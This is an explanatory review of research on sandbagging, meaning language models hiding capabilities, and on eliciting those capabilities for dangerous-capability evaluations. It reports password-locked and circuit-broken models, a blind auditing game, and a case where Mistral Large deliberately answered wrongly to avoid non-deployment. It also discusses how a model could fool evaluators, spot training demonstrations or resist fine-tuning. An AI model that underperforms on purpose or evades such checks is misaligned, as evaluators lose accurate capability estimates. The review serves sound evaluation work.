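Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The main tasks were writing code, solving math problems, explaining what was wrong with code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without using the password.

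On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden capability. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that long answers need fewer examples because they are more informative and harder to memorise. A choice between A, B, C and D carries at most two bits, so a model could memorise four such answers without changing how it answers anything else.

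Training on examples from one branch of mathematics also unlocked the others, and this often worked even when the researchers had locked each branch with a different password.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their own best, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude, and that their result weakens the conclusions from such a test. The same problem will arise whenever a model is better at a task than the people or models supplying the examples.

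If evaluators have no good examples to train on but a program can recognise good answers, they can use reinforcement learning instead. This often worked, but success depended on how good the locked model's visible answers were. In one method, the model wrote 640 solutions per round and then trained on the best 64. If 10% of its solutions are correct, all 64 can be correct. If only 1% are correct, about 58 of the 64 will be wrong. Greenblatt and colleagues saw much poorer results on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model that could solve hardly any of the problems. For some of the planted models in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning failed to restore performance, but training on correct examples succeeded.

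### The Elicitation Game

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, ICML 2025) tested a wider range of methods on models whose hidden capabilities were meant to be harder to uncover. Some models were password-locked, and others had also gone through circuit breaking, a further stage of training that changes a model's internal activity. Jang and colleagues note that fine-tuning generally worked best. Tan and colleagues report that steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, largely failed on the circuit-broken models.

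Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, later tested these models again. These are the accuracies they reached with four methods:

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
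| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |

All four models are versions of Mistral, but no method is best on all of them. Solved examples did twice as well as full fine-tuning on one password-locked model and less than half as well on one circuit-broken model. Fine-tuning's poor results on the password-locked models also conflict with the earlier finding that it works best. The number and source of the training examples may explain the conflict, since Greenblatt and colleagues found that both can matter. An evaluator who tried only one of these methods could have underestimated a model's score by 20 or 30 points.

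### Five models and a blue team

Evaluators usually don't know whether a model is hiding anything. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) recreated this uncertainty in a blind test. A red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, came from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and did worse on some tests unless a password was present. Cedar answered like a much smaller Llama on most of the tests, while Oak underperformed only on a set of computer-security puzzles. The other three models were benign, although two had odd habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning.

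A blue team had to find the sandbaggers. In the first phase, it spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying out prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. These were its estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging:

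| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The team was right about a model if it gave a sandbagger at least a 90% chance of sandbagging, or a benign model at most 50%. It was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. In its first report, the team was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

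Yew was a padded copy, with layers that did nothing, of the small Llama that the team had been given as a trusted model for comparison. The team expected a bigger model to do better and became suspicious when Yew didn't. An AI transcript analysis tool flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test as a possible sign that the model was aiming for a middling result.

Five models are too few to show that the team's methods were worse than guessing. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time. But a team that called every model benign would have got three right. The rules also rewarded extreme probabilities, so the estimates may overstate how sure the team was. In an earlier trial with easier models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms.

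### Restoring performance is easier than detecting sandbagging

The blue team changed its mind about Cedar after training it on single examples. For each test, the team took one transcript of a Claude Opus model solving a problem, trained Cedar on it repeatedly, and kept the version that improved most. Cedar's scores rose most on the tests where it had hidden the most ability, and ended up higher than its scores when given the password.

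The team ran out of time to do this for Oak on the security puzzles. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. Recovery by the formula above would be about 270%. At least 22 of the 35 points must have come from something other than removing the planted underperformance, so the training either taught Oak something or brought out ability that the password didn't.

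That also happened with models that had no hidden capabilities. Training on one example raised Baobab's score on the science test by 10 points, and the trusted Llama gained 10 points on a group of reasoning problems. In most cases, training on one game of tic-tac-toe brought models close to a perfect score, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. Luck probably inflated all these gains slightly, because only the most improved version of each model was kept.

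Suppose one model in 100 sandbags, and training on one example raises the score by at least 10 points in every sandbagger and in 20% of benign models. Among 100 models, about 21 will show the rise, and only one of them will be a sandbagger. An evaluator who wants an accurate score can use the higher result for all 21, but would be wrong about 20 of them if they treated the rise as proof of concealment.

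Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on examples from a test before relying on that test's results, whether or not they suspect hidden capabilities. Examples from other tests don't always work. Training Cedar on most of the tests raised its scores on others, but training Oak on other tests didn't improve its performance on the security puzzles. Training either model not to refuse harmful requests didn't help, although it had worked in earlier studies. Developers may be unable to write any correct examples for open-ended work such as research.

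### Adding noise to the weights

If a model's underperformance depends on a fragile mechanism, random damage might break that mechanism before it destroys the skill. Tice and colleagues tested this by adding small random numbers, or noise, to a model's weights. They tried 100 strengths of noise with five random draws each, and divided the best resulting accuracy by the accuracy without noise.

For models answering normally, this ratio stayed between 1.00 and 1.14. It was higher when the researchers told models to underperform, in all 17 combinations of model and test for which they had repeated measurements. On a test of hazardous knowledge, Mistral-7B's ratio rose from 1.05 when it answered normally to 2.48 when it was told to underperform, while Llama-3-8B's rose only from 1.07 to 1.18. Two password-locked models had ratios of 3.1 and 5.0. The ratio depends heavily on the starting score,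 since a model that goes from 5% to 50% has a ratio of 10, while one that goes from 45% to 90% has a ratio of 2.

One case is closer to sandbagging in the full sense. Mistral Large was asked to do its best on 30 school mathematics problems, but while looking through files it found a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well. It solved two-thirds of the problems and sometimes wrote that it would give a wrong answer to stay within the limit. Two of the noisy versions solved all 30 and didn't mention the note in their reasoning. Luck can't plausibly explain this result, even allowing for the selection of the best of 500 noisy models. If each problem had an independent two-in-three chance of being solved, a model would solve all 30 about once in 190,000 tries.

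Taylor and colleagues got much weaker results on Cedar and Oak. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models were underperforming and 1.04 on tasks where they were not. A model that started at 40% would reach 43.8% on the first kind of task and 41.5% on the second, a difference that a test with 100 questions would easily miss. Niyigaba and colleagues had even less success with the models from *The Elicitation Game*. Accuracy with noise was about 16% for the password-locked models and close to zero for the circuit-broken ones. A rise under noise is a good reason to investigate a model further, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden capabilities.

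### Scores below chance

Clinical psychologists use a multiple-choice test to detect people who exaggerate memory problems. Someone who remembers nothing will still get some answers right by guessing. A patient who scores much worse than guessing would probably knows the right answers and is avoiding them.

On 100 four-option questions, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 4.3$. The probability of getting 10 or fewer by guessing is about 1 in 7,300. If a model can answer 60 of the questions but deliberately gets all of those wrong and guesses on the other 40, it will average 10 correct answers, so a test for below-chance scores will often detect it. If the same model chooses at random throughout, it will average 25, the same as a model that can't answer any of the questions. If it imitates a weaker model that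 can answer 20 questions and guesses on the rest, it will average 40, which is above chance, so the test will show nothing unusual.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether three small models would score below chance when told to underperform deliberately. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects. The questions had ten options, so chance was 10%. None of the 12 scores was below chance, and the lowest was 15.6%.

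Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction. Llama-3-8B followed it by favouring certain positions in the list, choosing option E 32% of the time and option F 26%. As a result, on physics questions where E was correct, it did 33 percentage points better than when answering honestly.

Cacioli also told the models to pick the answer least likely to be correct. Qwen's accuracy then fell as low as 2.4% and Phi's to 3%. So these two models could avoid correct answers, but they didn't do so when told to underperform. A model can also score below chance without deliberately underperforming, for example when questions play on a common misconception, but that would be unlikely to produce a score as low as 2.4%.

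The bias towards certain positions might itself be a warning sign. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), the follow-up experiment, rotated the options in 2,000 questions. Llama chose E 51% of the time before the rotation and 50% after it, although each letter now had different content. Its accuracy was 72% when the right answer was at E and 4% when it was at A. However, it gave the same letter before and after the rotation on only 37% of questions, short of the 50% Cacioli had set in advance as proof that it was choosing by position. The overall preference for E is clear, but the experiment tested only one small model following one blunt instruction. A model that imitated a weaker model's answers would probably not show this preference.

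### Networks of attention heads

Niyigaba and colleagues looked for signs of sandbagging in models' attention heads, the transformer components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They gave each model 400 MMLU questions, once with an instruction to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. In each condition, they measured how closely the activity of every pair of heads varied together and kept the strongest 25% of pairs as links in a network. They then used the honest answers to divide the heads into communities, and measured how well each head was linked to the rest of its community.

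They did this for four models, using four ways of finding communities. The links within communities became sparser under sandbagging in all 16 comparisons. The average head's links to its own community, as a share of all the links it could have, fell by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points. Rewording the honest instruction changed this share by at most 0.24 points. The 16 comparisons are weaker evidence than 16 independent tests would be, because they involve only four models. The smallest drop is also not much larger than the largest change from rewording.

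The researchers next switched off the heads that had lost the most links. This recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off the same number of random heads, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. Training small adjustments to those heads recovered much more. Mistral-24B scored about 24% on MMLU when it was underperforming, 68% after full fine-tuning and 71% after this more limited training. The limited training's results also varied less between runs.

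On the four models from *The Elicitation Game*, the same training reached 52%, 52%, 57% and 39%, in the order of the table above. It did clearly better than the prompting methods only on the fourth model. On the other three, writing the start of the model's answer or giving it five examples worked about as well or better, without any training.

This approach also needs a condition in which the model answers honestly. An auditor can ask for honest answers, but if the model underperforms regardless of the prompt, the two networks may look alike.

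### Planted and natural concealment

Researchers planted the underperformance in nearly all these models, and concealment that arose in ordinary training might work differently. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons to think it would be harder to undo. A password-locked model can follow a simple rule, whereas concealment that arose naturally might depend on the context in complicated ways. The researchers had also just trained their models to do well at the hidden task, so the skill may have been unusually easy to bring back. And on most tasks, the models' visible answers were good enough to give reinforcement learning something to reward.

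In a partial check of this with very small models trained on a toy task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. The number was still small, which is mildly reassuring.

Defenders of model organisms reply that a method that fails on a planted case shouldn't be trusted on a harder one. This is a good argument against relying on prompts to expose sandbagging, since the blue team's prompts raised some benign models' scores more than Cedar's. But it assumes that the planted case is easier, which Taylor and colleagues explain isn't always true. Their models had learned when to underperform directly from training, so they didn't need to reason about it in writing, whereas Mistral Large did write down its reasons. An auditor who relied on reading a model's reasoning would have missed Cedar and caught Mistral Large,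 so failure on a planted model shouldn't rule out a method that uses evidence the planted model was unlikely to produce.

Success on planted models is also hard to generalise. Tan and colleagues gave three small models the same kind of underperformance in four ways. They tried to undo it by resetting one component of a model's internal state, at a single layer, to its honest value. This restored the capability in 28 of 33 runs when the underperformance came from prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, with a median recovery of 96%. When it came from circuit breaking, the method failed at every layer. Testing only the other three would have made the method look more reliable than it is.

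Training on one correct example has the best record of any method in the auditing game, but that record covers only two sandbagging models, both built from the same Llama model. A method that worked on only 22% of such models would succeed on two out of two about 5% of the time. Evidence from models that nobody trained to underperform is even scarcer. In these studies, it comes mainly from one model, Mistral Large, tested on 30 problems with a note that the researchers wrote.

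## When failed tests show that a model cannot do something

A developer testing an ordinary model has no password that reveals its full score. When the model fails a test for a dangerous skill, the developer has to argue from the failure to the conclusion that the model lacks the skill. Suppose the chemistry company writes 100 new problems, each asking for a plan to make an unfamiliar compound, and the model solves none of them. The safety officer concludes that customers won't get working plans from it either. That conclusion rests on four premises:

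1. The test problems fairly represent the task that matters.
2. The testers' elicitation was strong enough to bring out whatever skill the model has.
3. The model didn't hold back.
4. Later users won't get more out of the model than the testers did.

Any one of these premises can be false while the others are true. The problems might all concern one family of compounds. The testers might have left out a database that any chemist would use. The model might underperform on tests, as Cedar did, or a customer might build a better scaffold next year. If the officer is 90% sure of each premise, and her doubts are independent, she can be only about 66% sure that all four are true.

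A failed test can be strong evidence that a model lacks a skill, although Gwern is right that sampling can't prove the absence of knowledge. The strength of the evidence depends on how often a model with the skill would fail the same test. If the officer starts with even odds and a skilled model would fail only 5% of the time, the failure lowers her probability that the model has the skill to about 5%. If a skilled model would fail half the time, perhaps because of a bad prompt, the probability drops only to 33%. Repeating the test wouldn't lower it much further, because a prompt that made a skilled model fail once would probably do so again.

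### No successes in 100 trials

Even with perfect elicitation, a small test can't rule out a rare success. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials, it fails them all with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that an evaluator can't reject at 95% confidence after $n$ failures is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model fails all 100 trials, the upper bound on its success rate is about 3%. A model with a true success rate of 1 in 10,000 would show no successes in 99% of such tests, but would succeed about 100 times in a million uses.

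The evaluator needs about 30,000 trials without a success to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000. Being 95% confident that a million uses will produce fewer than one success on average takes about three million such trials, or three times the number of uses.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the company had instead recorded its 100 failures by making ten attempts at each of ten problems. If the model either reliably solves a given problem or never does, the repeat attempts add no information, and the sample size is effectively ten. The upper bound on the share of problems that the model can solve is then 26%, not 3%.

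If a model only rarely produces a working plan, that plan is of little use to someone who can't tell it from the ones that fail. But when the model's action is itself harmful, as when an agent deletes a company's files, a rare success does damage whether or not anyone recognises it.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A count of failures doesn't show how close the model came to succeeding. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this missing information to predict behaviour that a test was too small to show. For each prompt, it measures an elicitation probability, the chance that a single sampled answer shows the behaviour. A prompt with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will nearly always look harmless to someone who tries it once.

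Much of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few worst prompts, so Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst prompt will be as the number of prompts grows. They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

which rises with $p$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with things like record floods, gives a reason to expect the highest scores to follow a simple pattern. Once $n$ is large enough, the score of the worst prompt among $n$ should rise roughly in a straight line with $\ln n$. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

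Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer 0.03% of the time ($-\ln p = 8$), and the worst of 1,000 does so 1.8% of the time ($-\ln p = 4$). If the line continues, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves $-\ln p$. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then produce a harmful answer 14% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 would do so 37% of the time. A developer who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would most likely have seen no harmful answer.

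Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each substance. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one sentence of instructions, which they could compute without sampling. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

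Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the bad misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

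A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer feel safe.

A deployment can also be risky even when each prompt carries little risk. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 86%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk for up to 500,000 prompts. When they used 1,000 test prompts, their forecasts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

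In a more realistic check, they sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would produce a key term in more than half of its answers.

These results support forecasting over two or three orders of magnitude when the prompts are the same kind as those tested. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries, but they didn't test it at that scale. They also didn't study what happens when users change their prompts, as attackers do after each refusal.

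The method is better suited to predicting lapses than to showing that a model cannot do something. The models in these experiments usually knew the instructions and declined to give them. If a model almost never succeeds at a long task, an evaluator who samples its answers will see only zeros and have no high scores to fit. Computing the probability of one correct answer directly doesn't solve this, because a long task may have millions of correct answers.

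### When elicitation bounds risk

Forecasts of this kind take the elicitation as given. To infer a limit on risk from a failed test, a developer also has to show that nothing in deployment will elicit more capability than the test did. Redwood Research divides this work into four steps. The developer first chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of working synthesis plans that customers obtain in a month, and builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one or contains easier parts of it. The developer then elicits the best performance on the proxy task and extrapolates from the result to a limit on the original risk.

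Elicitation has to account for people who might get more out of the model through better prompts, scaffolds or fine-tuning. Developers can hire a red team to play these attackers and so bound how much more they could get. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the lone terrorists they stand in for and are likely to be more skilled. The contractors couldn't match the whole open-source community, but a developer that keeps the weights secure on its own servers can repeat the test whenever someone publishes a better method. Once the weights are public, no red team can stand in for everyone who might work on them in future.

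Something in deployment may also unlock an ability the model didn't show in tests. Comparing the red team's skills with the attackers' doesn't bound this risk. The developer needs a version of the model that performs at least as well in the test as the deployed model might in use.

One way to get such a version is to prompt a helpful-only model. If a model performs badly because it dislikes anything harmful, it will show that aversion throughout its helpfulness training, so the training will probably remove it. This argument fails if the model holds back only on a few important tasks, because the training may never include them. The developer then needs separate evidence that sandbagging is unlikely. Redwood Research suggests checking whether the model can think of sandbagging as a strategy, whether its scores follow the trend from earlier models, and whether it does better on easy problems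 than on hard ones.

When Redwood Research wrote its analysis, it didn't think models were capable of targeted sandbagging. That is harder to assume now that the newest Anthropic models often consider whether they are being tested. Still, a model that sandbags on only a few tasks may produce suspicious scores, and ordinary training is more likely to correct one that sandbags on many. This is less reassuring for unusual skills, where nobody knows what score to expect.

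Fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task is the stronger method, but it depends on three claims:

| Claim | When it fails |
|---|---|
| A model that holds back on the test tasks also holds back on the training tasks. | The developer has few tasks, the two sets differ, or the model can tell demonstrations from its own writing. |
| Holding back leads to a lower reward or a higher loss. | Graders can't recognise the model's best work, or the people writing examples are worse at the task than the model. |
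| Training removes behaviour that lowers the reward or raises the loss. | There are too few examples, the behaviour is too rare to matter much, or the model interferes with the training. |

Suppose a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks evenly between training and testing. If the model holds back on just one task, there is a 50% chance that the task is in the test set, where training may not stop the model from holding back. A larger sample would help, but developers often make the two sets different to keep fine-tuning from teaching the skill they want to measure. The more the sets differ, the easier it is for a model to hold back on only one set.

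A model may also detect that a worked example contains words it would have been unlikely to write. It could then imitate the examples during training and go back to underperforming when it writes its own answers. Redwood Research suggests mixing human-written passages into the model's own text at irregular intervals, so that the model can't predict which kind of text comes next.

A model trained to imitate people may not do its best work, even if it cooperates. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did, so a model trained to copy the experts might give up a strategy that suits it better. Reinforcement learning lets a model search for its own strategies, but the model could deliberately avoid the good ones so that training never rewards them. Redwood Research thinks people could often prevent this by telling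 the model which strategy to try and checking that it does.

A good argument supports the last claim in the table. A model that is sandbagging has to reason its way to a bad answer, and training can improve the answer by removing that reasoning. This is a simple change, so it should take few examples, and the results with password-locked models fit this. It is less clear that training would work on a skill that didn't itself come from training of this kind. For example, a model trained on tasks that last days might be able to learn from experience over a month. Developers might have no practical way to train it for that long, so they couldn't use training to bring out the full skill.

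### An evaluator who can't see the difference

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) sets out a theory of how an evaluator's own limits also restrict what a test can establish. The theory represents each evaluator or model by the inputs it can tell apart.

Suppose that the inputs are worked solutions to mathematics problems. Each has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, so there are 20 possible inputs. The evaluator reads only the final answer, and therefore can't tell a valid solution ending in 7 from a flawed one ending in 7. In what Mahran calls the echo test, the evaluator sends the model a solution and accepts any reply that looks the same to the evaluator. Here, that means any solution with the same final answer. Three models might take this test:

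| Model | What it can distinguish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Final answers, and valid from flawed reasoning | Can pass on all 20 inputs by always replying with a valid solution that has the right final answer |
| Equal | Final answers only | Can pass with exactly the same replies |
| Coarse | Final answers, except that it mistakes 8 for 3 | Gives the same reply to 3 and 8, so it must fail on one of them |

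An evaluator can identify a model that makes coarser distinctions than the evaluator does, because a model can't respond to a distinction it doesn't detect. But the evaluator can't tell whether a model makes finer distinctions or only equally fine ones, because a model can ignore distinctions it does detect.

To state this generally, write $s \equiv_A s'$ if evaluator $A$ can't tell input $s$ from input $s'$, and use $\equiv_B$ in the same way for model $B$. The model draws every distinction that the evaluator draws if

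$$s \equiv_B s' \;\Rightarrow\; s \equiv_A s'$$

Mahran proves that such a model can pass every test the evaluator can grade, if each input has an acceptable reply. It can also exactly imitate any model whose behaviour depends only on distinctions the evaluator can draw. But if a model confuses two inputs that have no acceptable reply in common, it will fail on at least one of them when the evaluator tries both. A pass on the echo test therefore sets a minimum for what the model can distinguish. Unless the model was cooperating, a failure does not show that it missed a distinction.

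A sharper evaluator can help, but a model can still hide an ability from it. Suppose a second evaluator checks whether the reasoning is valid. If the sharp model cooperates, it can now pass by returning every solution unchanged, which shows that it can judge the reasoning. To hide this ability, it can keep replying with valid solutions and fail on all ten flawed ones. The equal model gives the same replies and fails on the same ten. Mahran concludes that a safety case that uses behaviour alone to argue that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model cooperated.

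The theory also implies that failure is not a reliable sign of concealment. An evaluator who treated it as one in the first version of the test would accuse the coarse model, which is honest, and clear the sharp one even if it was hiding something. The blue team in the auditing game made a similar mistake when it became suspicious of Yew, an honest small model.

The proofs rely on the strong assumptions that a model always gives the same reply to the same input and remembers nothing between questions. If its replies are random, a model that confuses two inputs might pass on both by luck, with a probability of at most 1 in 4, or 1 in 1,024 if the evaluator tries each input five times. A pass guarantees the minimum only if the evaluator tries every input, which is impossible with a language model. The proofs also show only that a suitable imitation exists. To carry it out, the model would have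 to know how the weaker model answers each question and be able to work out those answers.

A system can also distinguish inputs without being able to do the task. A program that only copies its input passes every echo test but cannot solve any problem. Mahran acknowledges that a system able to copy its prompt counts as distinguishing every prompt from every other. Most language models can do this, so the part of the theory that identifies coarse models does little to explain why language models fail at chemistry.

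The part about imitation matters more here. Like Santos-Grueiro's proof about goals, it follows quickly from its assumptions and gives no probability that a real model would behave this way. It also doesn't cover fine-tuning or adding noise, which change the model, so evaluators could restore the performance of password-locked models without contradicting the theorem.

### Safety margins and legal duties

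Someone deciding whether to release a model could accept all of this and reply that the decision doesn't require proof. Engineers, for example, estimate the heaviest load a bridge is likely to carry and build it to hold more. Redwood Research accepts a version of this argument, saying that elicitation needn't remove all underperformance if the safety margin is large enough, and that companies can reasonably use simplifying approximations for now, as long as these are clear and well-motivated.

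Suppose experts judge that a model would be dangerous if it scored 60 on a test. The largest gain in the auditing game's results for Oak was 35 points. A gain of that size would bring a model that scores 15 up to only 50, but would bring one that scores 30 up to 65. The developer could release the first model and keep testing the second. A larger gain may be possible, but this estimate gives the decision a basis that others can criticise and improve.

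The acceptable bound also depends on the harm. An upper bound of 3% may be fine for a rude poem, but it would be far too high if one success could cause an epidemic.

This approach is sensible when models fail for ordinary reasons and improve gradually. It works less well for tasks with many steps, where a modest gain on each step can make rare successes common. If a plan needs 20 correct judgements, raising the success rate on each from 85% to 95% raises the share of plans that work from about 4% to 36%. A margin based on complete plans could look wide and then disappear with one new model, so it is safer to base the margin on individual judgements.

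A margin also gives little protection against deliberate concealment. Developers can use earlier models to estimate how much elicitation usually adds, but a model that controls its own score can make the margin look arbitrarily wide. Developers therefore need separate evidence that the model isn't deliberately underperforming. By Mahran's theorem, the unchanged model's behaviour alone can't provide that evidence, but training the model or examining its internals might.

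The EU's Code of Practice requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation. It also requires testers to match the skill of likely misusers, which addresses what people can extract from the model, and to minimise deception during tests, which addresses what the model might do differently in deployment. Redwood Research distinguishes the same two risks.

Meeting this standard doesn't establish that a model lacks a skill, because even state-of-the-art methods may miss it. Those methods also improve, so a negative result that met the requirement in January could be too weak to rely on by December.

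### Anthropic's judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic faced this kind of decision in November 2026, when it released a model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes the two thresholds the company uses for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached only CB-1, and decided that the next version, Mythos 5.2, hadn't reached CB-2 either.

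In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with that decision and quotes some of the evidence. In one exercise, people with relevant expertise used the model to write reports about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Another scenario concerned rare earths. Graders had never given any of the reports more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but often overestimated how new an idea was and cited work that was only loosely relevant.

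Other results suggest that Mythos 5.2 helps a lot. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with Opus 5.5, an earlier model. In the bacteriophage exercise, 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, as did 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth exercise. These are estimates and opinions, but they are still evidence that the model is useful to experts.

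The low feasibility scores are the best evidence for Anthropic's conclusion, although the sample was small. Even if all 32 participants had written separate reports and none had scored above 3, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a report scores higher would be about 9%. Some participants worked in teams, so there were probably fewer reports and the bound should be higher.

The tests also may not have elicited the model's full abilities. Teams reported significant problems with the products and tools they used, and Anthropic said these problems weren't necessarily due to the model's abilities. Better software might therefore improve the results without any change to the model. It is also unclear how well exercises about bacteriophages and rare earths represent designing a weapon.

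There is less reason to suspect that Mythos 5.2 held back. Its poor judgement about which ideas are new seems more likely to be a real weakness, because earlier models had it too. Mowshowitz also describes the latest results as a modest improvement all round, which fits the ordinary trend that Redwood Research would look for. Still, the reports alone couldn't rule out that the model was quietly giving bad advice, since that would look the same.

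Mowshowitz's main complaint is that Anthropic hasn't made clear what higher result would have crossed the threshold. He says Anthropic collects a lot of data "and then we vibe", though he thinks this usually leads to good decisions. Without a stated limit, outsiders can't tell how far below the threshold a score of 3 is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists a change to the company's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which makes it harder to compare judgements over time.

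He also doubts that these tests would detect a step change in advance. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the faults that now limit the models. The 20-judgement example shows how feasible plans could stay rare while a model's judgement improves, then become common after one more improvement. Anthropic could get earlier warning by testing that judgement separately, for instance by asking the model to pick out the new ideas from a list that experts have assessed.

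The improvement might also come from a scaffold that checks the model's ideas against the literature. A test from November could then be out of date by spring, even though the model's weights hadn't changed. Anthropic controls access to the model, so it could repeat the exercise with the new scaffold and tighten the safeguards if the scores rose.

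## How test design leaves capabilities unseen

Using a different exercise could have changed Anthropic's results as much as using a better scaffold. A test can miss an ability because of its tasks, budget or scoring, even when the model cooperates fully and the prompts are good.

### Tasks that nobody tried

An evaluator can find an ability only by setting a task that uses it. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 designed three working electronic devices from scratch in testing before release. An evaluator who ran only coding tests and multiple-choice exams wouldn't have discovered this ability.

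Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, calculates how much an evaluator can miss in this way. In a simplified case, a system answers yes or no to each kind of request, with an unknown probability of saying yes. The evaluator can measure $m$ kinds of request exactly and has to guess the rest. If $p_i$ is the share of all requests that belong to the $i$-th most common kind, the smallest average error that the evaluator can guarantee is

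$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i\right)$$

The half comes from guessing 50% for every unmeasured kind, which can be wrong by at most 0.5. If the measured kinds make up 70% of requests, the overall error is at most 0.15. But if no request repeats exactly, as is nearly true of long prompts, that limit stays at 0.5 however many tests the evaluator runs.

This worst case assumes that a model's behaviour on one request tells us nothing about its behaviour on any other. Real models are more predictable. For example, a model that can add 38 and 47 can probably add 39 and 46. Evaluators rely on this predictability, which is weakest for tasks unlike any in the test.

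One response is to have a model invent the tasks. In 2025, Lu, Hu and Clune proposed automated capability discovery, in which one model acts as a scientist and another as its subject. The scientist writes a task and a way to score it, tests the subject on it, and then proposes a new task that differs from those already in its archive. They applied this method to GPT, Claude and Llama models. It produced thousands of distinct tasks, which they grouped into dozens of areas of ability and failure. People who checked the automatic scores mostly agreed with them.

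An evaluator can also estimate how much such a search has left to find. If 120 of 1,000 tasks each belong to a category that has come up only once, the chance that the next task opens a new category is about 12%. (Kalai and colleagues' bound on errors about birthdays uses the same statistic.) The estimate covers only categories the scientist would eventually propose, so it leaves out tasks the scientist can't imagine or can't grade, and tasks that need equipment or days of work.

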